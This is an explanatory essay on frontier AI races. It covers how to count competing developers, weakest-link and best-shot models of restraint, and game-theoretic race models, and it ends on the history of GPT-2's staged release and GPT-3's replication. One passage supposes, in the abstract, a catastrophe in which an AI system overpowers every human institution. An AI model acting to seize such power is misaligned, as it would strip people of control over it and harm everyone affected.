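# How many players are in the frontier AI race, and can the ones behind undo restraint?

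## What counts as a player in an AI race

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The usual worry is that safety work takes time, and a developer that spends the time may lose its place to one that doesn't. This is why people are interested in restraint, which means choosing to develop or release AI more slowly, or with more safety work, than competition alone would lead to. A developer can restrain itself alone, but its rivals may carry on. If they all held back together, nobody would lose ground, but they would first have to agree, which gets harder as their number grows. So it matters how many players there are, and whether developers who are behind can undo what the leaders agree to.

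The word "player" is ambiguous in an AI race. It could mean a company that rents its chips, a company that owns them, a laboratory a year behind the best, or a government that could shut any of them down.

### The frontier, and how far behind it a developer is

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A leader is a developer at the frontier, and a follower (or laggard) is one behind it that is still building similar systems. The distance between them is a length of time, the lag: if the frontier reached some level in January and a follower reaches the same level in August, the follower's lag is seven months. (This is not a forecast of when the follower will catch up. It may stay seven months behind forever.)

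Measuring a lag requires putting very different models on one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners need to rank students who took different exams. A model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness α, has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so its expected score is one half when C equals D. Epoch AI fits all the values of C, D and α together. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

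The ECI may understate how far behind followers are, because developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Publication also makes it harder to say who counts as a player, since someone who has trained nothing can download such a model and start from there.

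Another factor is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to do research and to train and run models. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

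The compute an AI developer uses can differ from what it or its parent company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind has no access to much of Google's compute because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere. SpaceX trains its own models and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. Use is the better guide to who is racing, but ownership might be the better guide to who could stop a race by switching something off.

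### Three ways to count

The simplest way to count players is to count each developer within a stated lag of the frontier as one. The result depends on the lag chosen. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Over that whole period, a three-month cutoff excludes every Chinese developer and makes the race look all-American, while a 15-month cutoff always includes at least one and makes it look like a contest between two powers.

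A headcount also treats a giant and a minnow alike. The effective number of players corrects for this. Take each player's share of something that matters (compute, say), square the shares, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If n players have equal shares, each share is 1/n, the squares add up to 1/n, and N equals n. Unequal shares pull N below the headcount, because squaring shrinks a small share far more than a large one. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists and competition authorities use to measure market concentration. Its reciprocal became familiar through political science, where *"Effective" Number of Parties* (Laakso and Taagepera, 1979) applied it to western European party systems. A value of 4.14 means that the system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 parties of equal size, as a guide from Trinity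 College Dublin explains.

The effective number of players, N, can fall even when the number of firms rises. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the compute, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so N is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If two firms hold 50 and 40 percent and ten more hold 1 percent each, the squares are 0.25, 0.16 and ten times 0.0001, which add up to 0.411, so N is about 2.4 with twelve firms.

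This is a useful correction, but the Trinity guide also warns against treating the effective number as the actual number of parties, and the same caution applies to AI developers. The effective number can also hide dominance. If one firm has 70 percent of a market and thirty firms have 1 percent each, N is 2.0, the same as for two equal firms. For the five American laboratories with the most compute at the end of 2025, N is about 4.5 on Epoch AI's estimates, close to the actual count of five.

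Anyone trying to arrange a slowdown needs a third count, the necessary parties, which is the smallest set of developers or states whose joint restraint would hold back the frontier for a stated time. Suppose developers A and B are at the frontier, C is five months behind and D is twelve months behind. If only A and B stop, C reaches their level after five months and then passes it. So a three-month pause needs only A and B, a nine-month pause also needs C, and an eighteen-month pause needs all four. On these assumptions, the necessary parties are the same as a headcount of every developer whose lag behind the frontier is shorter than the pause.

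The list depends on the assumption that C and D keep up their pace whatever A and B do, and they might not. If C makes progress partly by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, then a pause by the leaders slows C down too, and the list gets shorter. If the pause sends customers and researchers to C, then C speeds up, and the list for a pause of the same length gets longer.

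The number of players also depends on who signs the agreement. Seven companies in two countries would count as seven players in a voluntary agreement among companies, but they might count as only two in a treaty between their governments, if both governments can make their companies comply.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Whether a small player matters depends on how the separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had nearly always assumed one answer, addition, when there are others of practical importance. A public good is something that everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it, and Hirshleifer compared three rules for how much of it a community gets:

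- Under the sum rule, the community gets the total of what its members put in, as with donations to a common fund.
- Under the weakest-link rule, it gets the *minimum*. If each neighbour builds one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch decides who gets wet.
- Under the best-shot rule, it gets the *maximum*. If many laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough.

Adding a firm with 1 percent of the compute to a market of two equally large firms, and shrinking their shares to make room, raises the effective number from 2.00 to 2.04. Under the sum rule, that small increase roughly matches the added firm's importance. Under the weakest-link rule, it understates the added firm's importance, because that firm has as much power to ruin the outcome as either large one.

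Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply all three rules to AI. They put shared safety standards under the sum rule, but warn that developers may move to wherever requirements are lightest. They put research breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified, under best shot, since everyone could use them once somebody has found them. They apply the weakest-link rule to unsafe development, which could create risks for everyone wherever it happens, much as a disease can start in one place and cross borders.

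That last application is the contested one, and it seems to depend on what the catastrophe is. If the danger is a model that can walk an amateur through making a biological weapon, any developer with a good enough model can let that happen, even if a rival has a better model with better safeguards. This is a weakest-link problem among all developers past the dangerous level. If the danger is instead a system able to overpower every human institution *and* every other AI system, a model a year behind the frontier may be no threat, because stronger systems can help contain it. In that case, only the leaders' care would matter.

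But even in the second case, where capability follows a best-shot rule, restraint follows a weakest-link rule. The frontier is the capability of the most capable system, so keeping it down requires restraint from everyone who could push it up. The size of that group depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the most capable system is dangerous, the group consists of the developers who could get to the front during the pause, which is the same as the list of necessary parties. If the dangerous level is fixed, the group grows every year as followers pass a level that the leaders passed long ago. If the level moves upward because defences improve, some followers may never join the group.

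There is also a case for the sum rule, under which each developer adds a little to the total risk and none is decisive. If each of five developers independently runs a 1 percent chance of a disastrous accident in a given year, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If one of them became perfectly safe, that chance would fall by about one percentage point.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) draws a related distinction between situations that depend on a single actor and those that depend on some combination of actors. It also separates cases where individual and common interests align from cases where they conflict. The second distinction is easy to overlook when discussing weakest links, and it determines how much weight to give the most famous experiment on the subject.

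### Why group size is thought to matter

The experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). The design and numbers here follow Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). In groups of 14 to 16, students at Texas A&M University each picked an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the *lowest* effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all picked 7, and 70 cents if they all picked 1. A student who picked 7 when someone else picked 1 earned 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters announced the group's lowest effort, and the same students played again.

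Everyone picking the same whole number from 1 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. All the players prefer the equilibrium at 7, yet 72 percent of the students in the large groups had reached effort 1 within ten rounds. They understood the game, since 96 percent reached 7 by the fifth round when the experimenters made effort free. When effort cost money again, 84 percent were down at 1 within five rounds.

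Then some of the same students played in pairs, for the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed fixed, 90 percent of them reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though they had already seen effort collapse in large groups. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. So a small group alone wasn't enough to produce high effort. It seems to have helped a good deal that students with a fixed partner could hope to influence that partner's next choice.

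Simple arithmetic shows why group size should matter. If players can choose only the two extremes, 7 and 1, picking 7 does at least as well on average only if the chance that *all* the others pick 7 is at least one half. With one partner, a player needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the partner will pick 7. If the others act independently, the player needs to be about 84 percent confident in each of four others, or 95 percent in each of fifteen. Crawford's explanation is along these lines: players are uncertain what the others will do, and a doubt about any one person that would be harmless in a pair can make 7 a bad choice in a large group.

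Group size has this effect only in combination with the minimum rule. In a companion experiment where pay depended on the group's *median* effort, groups of nine settled at or near their first-round median instead of sliding to the bottom.

This seems to conflict with Hirshleifer, who concluded that people provide more of a public good, relative to the optimal amount, under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. He reasoned that nobody can free-ride, because when one person contributes less, the whole group gets less and others can't make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in the laboratory, but they had players move in turn, so later players could see what others had done and had less to guess about. The two results are compatible if the weakest-link rule prevents free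 riding but doesn't reduce mistrust.

The experiment is too pessimistic a guide to AI developers in some ways. Companies and governments can talk, sign agreements and inspect each other, and the students could do none of that. Seeing what others do may not be enough by itself, though. In a few sessions the experimenters announced every player's choice, and Crawford's reading is that it made little difference. The students also played only for pocket money, and Hirshleifer thought that disasters, where survival may depend on each person doing their duty, bring out unusual unselfishness. The groups had either 14 to 16 members or just two (three in one case), and the number of AI developers near the frontier may well fall in between. The students were also interchangeable, whereas a developer far behind the frontier may have no power to lower the minimum until it catches up.

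The experiment gives too optimistic a picture because it leaves out the prize for winning. A student who dropped to 1 while everyone else stayed at 7 earned 70 cents instead of $1.30, so defecting lost money. But a developer that skimps on safety while its rivals don't may win the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model from 2026, a firm that puts more of its resources into speed has a better chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, but has less left for safety. With such a prize, universal restraint may not be an equilibrium, and it can fail even among developers who trust each other about everything except what they would do to win. The formal race models that began to appear in 2013 assume such a prize.

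## 2013 to 2019: the first models of many-player races

The first of these models came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how careful a team would be if several teams were racing to build the first true AI and each could go faster by skimping on precautions. A journal version followed in 2016, and people who model AI races still start from the paper.

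### The rules of the 2013 race

1. There are n teams. Each gets a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and m equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
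5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number m sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions is worth one point, so at m = 1 the least capable team could barely tie with the most capable one by taking no precautions if the other took them all. At m = 10, recklessness only helps teams that were already fairly close.

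### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can overtake. Being less capable by Δ, it would have to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ. It prefers to overtake if

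s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can maintain safety of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.4.

The average risk depends on the average lead. If n points fall at random between 0 and m, they cut the range into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, m/(n + 1). The lead is one of those pieces, the one between the top two points. As long as m is no larger than e, the lead can't exceed e, so the leader's average safety is the average lead divided by e, and

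disaster risk = 1 − m/(e(n + 1)).

When m and e are both 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. The first few rivals add most of the risk. The third team adds about eight percentage points, and the tenth adds less than one.

These numbers are so high partly because enmity is at its maximum. In general, e is the gap in value between winning and seeing a rival win safely, divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. A team that values winning at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −9 has an enmity of only 0.1. With m still at 1, the risk is then 10 percent for two teams, 22 percent for five and 38 percent for ten. That is much lower, but it still more than doubles between two teams and five. (A later model of two rival states, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allows a disaster to cost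 more than a victory is worth, and they present this as a departure from the 2013 model. But the 2013 model already covers that case, as low enmity.)

Lowering enmity can reduce risk as much as reducing the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run about the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses one way to lower enmity, in which every firm pledges part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half, and value those causes as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves.

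### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. (They thought total ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.) Their formulas give these risks of disaster at m = 1:

| What each team knows | e = 1: 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | e = 0.5: 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
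|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% | 42% | 67% | 82% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This case also shows a second way in which adding teams makes the race more dangerous. If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m, however many rivals it has, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = m/(en). With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one that builds the AI, so it has less reason to avoid extra risk in its own design.

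The one exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk occurs when teams know only their own capability. Capable teams are then careful, while weak ones take risks. If m is large, a big field nearly always has a capable winner, so adding teams makes a reckless winner less likely, but only where the risk is already small. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once m passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent either way. At e = 1, the threshold is about 7.3, where the risk is about 2.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

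The ranking of the three cases depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states, so that a better score only improves the odds. They found that when small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for both states to see each other's capabilities than for each to see only its own. Otherwise, it is less dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are nearly level.

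### What followers do in the model

In the 2013 race with full information, followers never build anything, and only the second team limits the leader's safety. The third team has more ground to make up, so it would challenge the leader only at a level of safety higher than the second team allows. If the leader is at 0.9 and the second team is at 0.8, with e at 1, the leader's safety is 0.1. Adding eight more teams below 0.8 doesn't change this. But if the team at 0.8 disappears and the next is at 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5.

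So extra teams matter because they make a close second more likely. This assumes each newcomer is as likely as any other team to rank near the top. If the newcomers are mostly weak imitators, ten of them could join without shrinking the lead, and the formula's steady rise with n would be misleading.

A partial agreement also reduces the risk in this model. If the second team credibly promises not to overtake, the leader has to worry about the third team instead, and its average lead over the third team is twice as long. With five teams and m and e at 1, the risk falls from 83 to 67 percent. With ten teams it falls only from 91 to 82 percent, and getting it below 50 percent takes an agreement among the top six, who are the necessary parties in this model.

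In this model, followers can therefore undo a leader's restraint by threatening to overtake, but not by causing a disaster of their own, because the race ends when the first AI arrives and only the winner's safety counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. They found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, because safety then becomes a public good that each side would rather leave to the other.

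A long lead may also be less reassuring than the 2013 model suggests. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of states that deploy risky technologies, a laggard holds back until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk in that model when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Roussel and colleagues found similar conditions in their model, under which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to get ahead. In the 2013 model, a team far behind has no reason to gamble because it knows it can't win, but it might gamble once luck or time gives it a chance.

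### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with a race over many rounds. In each round a team plays safe or unsafe. A safe team pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, v. The teams split a market each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains, and it may also lose a round's income if inspectors catch it.

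In Han and colleagues' model, some players are always safe, some never are, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In a larger group, this third kind stays safe only while everyone else does. Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate whoever is earning more, to calculate which behaviour takes over in the long run.

In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two unsafe teams reach the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it to a setback with probability p. Teams therefore do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p > 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent if unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. But safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent at the same speed. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. Players who copy their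 opponents don't prevent this, because by the time they respond to an unsafe rival they have already lost the race.

With N teams, the lower threshold stays put and the upper one rises to

1 − 1/(N · H · v), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For v = 1.5 this is 78 percent with two teams, 88 with three, 94 with five and 98 with ten. All the teams start level, and a single unsafe team beats any number of safe ones, so a safe team gets a share of the prize only if every other team is safe too. The danger grows with the number of teams because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe one. In the 2013 model, it grows because a larger group is more likely to contain a team close to the leader.

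In a long race, the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, and safe behaviour does much better. The conflict then reverses, and teams are more careful than is good for their joint profits. Extra teams widen this conflict too, because each pays for its own safety while the market stays the same size. If the market is worth 6 per round, safety costs each team 1 and nobody inspects, the teams earn more together by all being safe only when the risk of a setback is above 33 percent with two teams, or 83 percent with five.

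Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion seems hasty for AI, because "welfare" in their model means the developers' average payoff. They tried a version in which a setback also hurts the other racers, and the thresholds for short races didn't change, but the model never includes people outside the race.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) put players on networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common in both short and long races, and the results suggest that influencing a well-connected minority could shift the whole population. They do not show that followers will copy a responsible leader, because the players differ only in their connections and any of them can reach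 the same speed. The simulated populations also had at least 100 members. A handful of laboratories that all compete with each other looks more like the fully connected case, where the original conflict remains.

People have also played a version of this race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants, matched in pairs. Contrary to their prediction, raising the maximum setback risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference. Participants played unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The effect of being behind fits the idea of a desperate follower, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the basic effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version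 (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

None of those races had more than two players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran races among two to five AI language models. The effect of group size varied from model to model, and more competitors did not generally lead to more unsafe play. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so these results are weak evidence about companies either way.

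### Coordination or inevitable defection

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued against treating a race to the bottom as inevitable. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from being first to market but don't usually compete by dropping safety tests, probably because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. On this view, racing is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. People can change the payoffs that create the problem.

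Take two companies, and let q be the probability that one of them gives to the other developing responsibly. It should do the same if

qA + (1 − q)B > qC + (1 − q)D,

where A is its payoff if both are responsible, B if it alone is, C if it alone cuts corners, and D if both do. Say A is 10, B is 0, C is 8 and D is 4. Then responsible development is the better choice if q is above two thirds. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone: cooperation is stable, but only with enough trust. If C is 12 instead, cutting corners is better whatever the other company does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

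Under this formula, cooperation becomes more likely with more trust, a higher A, a less painful B, a lower C and a lower D. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. This can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something more like a Stag Hunt, so people who rely on one-shot models are likely to be too pessimistic about cooperation.

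This is a good objection to the idea that defection is inevitable, but the number of companies still matters. Askell and colleagues considered only two. If one defector among five is enough to spoil the outcome, doubts compound as they do in the weakest-link games, and the two-thirds threshold rises to about 90 percent, which each company must reach in its confidence in each of the other four. They also agreed with the 2013 model that the problem is worse when the frontrunners are close, because cheating is worth more when it can change who wins.

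They cited one promise that addresses this situation, OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. In the 2013 model, that is the most valuable promise a second-placed team can make. Its value depends on whether rivals believe it and on who decides whether the leading project qualifies.

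Voluntary schemes in other industries have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can punish offenders.

### What the models leave out

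In the 2013 model, each player chooses only once, so nobody can watch a rival slow down and respond in kind. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), one of several recent economic models that let firms react to each other over time, makes this criticism explicitly. Han and colleagues allowed reactions, but their short races end before reactions can do any good. Askell and colleagues conceded that very fast AI progress would make the real race more like a one-shot game, so the 2013 assumption may still be a decent approximation.

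Both formal models also have a finish line, with one winner or a tie. Askell and colleagues thought AI might be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead without ever reaching an end. That could make restraint easier, because losing the lead for a year wouldn't be final. But laggards would also remain a threat, whereas in the models the race is over once someone wins. Roussel and colleagues noted about their own model that a state that has lost the race might still build its own superintelligence. If that second system can also cause a catastrophe, the leader's care isn't enough to prevent one.

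The number of teams is fixed from the start, and in the 2013 model each team's capability is drawn independently. No team enters because a rival's success has shown that the prize is real, or drops out because the next step costs too much. A leader's discoveries don't help the teams behind it, so a leader that slows down never slows its imitators. This is probably the most serious omission for the question of whether followers can undo restraint.

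## 2019 to 2022: from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In the 2010s models of AI races, teams could not learn from one another. Real developers learned a lot from each other between 2019 and 2022, so this period is a better test of whether followers can undo a leader's restraint. In those years OpenAI held back two language models (neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text), GPT-2 and GPT-3, and others tried to copy both. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google and Anthropic were still holding back their own chatbots.

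### GPT-2: a nine-month delay

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding that version for fear of malicious use and releasing a much smaller one. Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists the main worries as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

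OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It didn't start out with this schedule, and according to MIT Technology Review, it began calling the policy a "staged release" only in May. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

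OpenAI withheld the trained model but published a paper on how it worked, so others could try to rebuild it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt it. Several developers of similar systems followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, chose not to release the large version. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also withheld the large version of a similar model called GROVER. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a small version of its text generator. Meanwhile, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was withholding.

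Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, also built a copy of GPT-2. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes his struggles with Google's poorly documented chips. He planned to publish the copy but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In an *Addendum*, he reported that the copy was identical to GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse, so his decision mattered less than he had thought.

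A copy did get out in August, from Brown University. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a full-size version of GPT-2 and put it online. They adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most datasets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original. The students argued that the delay in releasing GPT-2 relied on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also argued that people needed large models to detect machine-written text.

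This is a mild form of the weakest-link problem. At least five groups were able to publish a copy, and several chose not to, but one release made their choice irrelevant.

The delay still seems to have been of some use. The copy appeared about six months after the announcement and two and a half months before OpenAI's own release, so it shortened a nine-month delay by less than a third. During that time, OpenAI's partners at Cornell found that 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times* (a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples). Other partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, larger models were public, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

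It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, more than two months after the Brown copy became public. GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous. If it had been, six months of warning might have been valuable, but the last two and a half months of restraint would not have protected anyone from people who could download the copy.

### GPT-3: who caught up, and how long it took

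OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI released no version for download. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, so the company could see how they used the model and could cut off their access.

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed account of what other developers did next. He looked for models of the same general kind as GPT-3 that had used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, about a third of GPT-3's total, and compared their abilities with GPT-3's. Most of the dates are his estimates of when training finished, and the months are counted from May 2020.

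| Model | Developer | Country | Date | Months | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | China | Oct 2020 | 5 | Larger but worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | UK | Dec 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | Plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | US | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
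| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | July 2021 | 14 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | Sept 2021 | 16 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google Research | US | Nov 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | US | Jan 2022 | 20 | Same size but worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience | France | July 2022 | 26 | Same size but worse |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | China | Aug 2022 | 27 | Probably better |

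The number of parameters is a poor guide to who had caught up. A rough rule is that training takes

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters but learned from only about 40 billion tokens, which makes 5 × 10²². So the first model to exceed GPT-3's size had about a sixth of its training, and Cottier was 90 percent confident that it was clearly less capable. (He didn't count it as "GPT-3-like", since it fell below his threshold.)

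Meta built OPT-175B as a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) called it comparable to GPT-3 at one-seventh of the carbon footprint. Cottier at first agreed, because it scored only about 2 percent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. His headline figure of 23 months for a successful replication is the time from GPT-3's paper to Meta's. But he later wrote that if he started the project again, he probably wouldn't class OPT-175B as a successful replication, and he added a note to the study that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. The 23-month figure is therefore better read as the time it took to copy GPT-3's size. The seven-month figure for Gopher isn't affected, because Gopher beat GPT-3 on most of the tasks DeepMind compared.

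### What slowed the followers and what helped them

The main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that the whole project, including experiments and failed runs, cost $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. For OPT-175B two years later, he estimated $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million for the project. Newer chips account for most of the drop. The next obstacle was finding people who could keep such a large training run working, though a developer with too few of them could compensate by spending more. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million in total, but four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it with $10 million.

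EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy co-founded to replicate GPT-3, lacked that money. It got free computing from a cloud company, but not enough, and in February 2022 it published a 20-billion-parameter model that was clearly weaker than GPT-3. BLOOM, a project led by Hugging Face, got further because French state research agencies paid about $3 million for its training. As far as Cottier could tell, no university, government laboratory or very small company had built a GPT-3-like model by itself.

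Google and DeepMind had the money and the engineers all along, but Cottier thinks they lacked OpenAI's conviction that making language models much larger would be worthwhile, and that GPT-3 gave them evidence for it. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, and that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to find an equally good model or the method behind it. He gave a range of one to 18 months for each guess and based them on spending trends and a few conversations. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind was already scaling up but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

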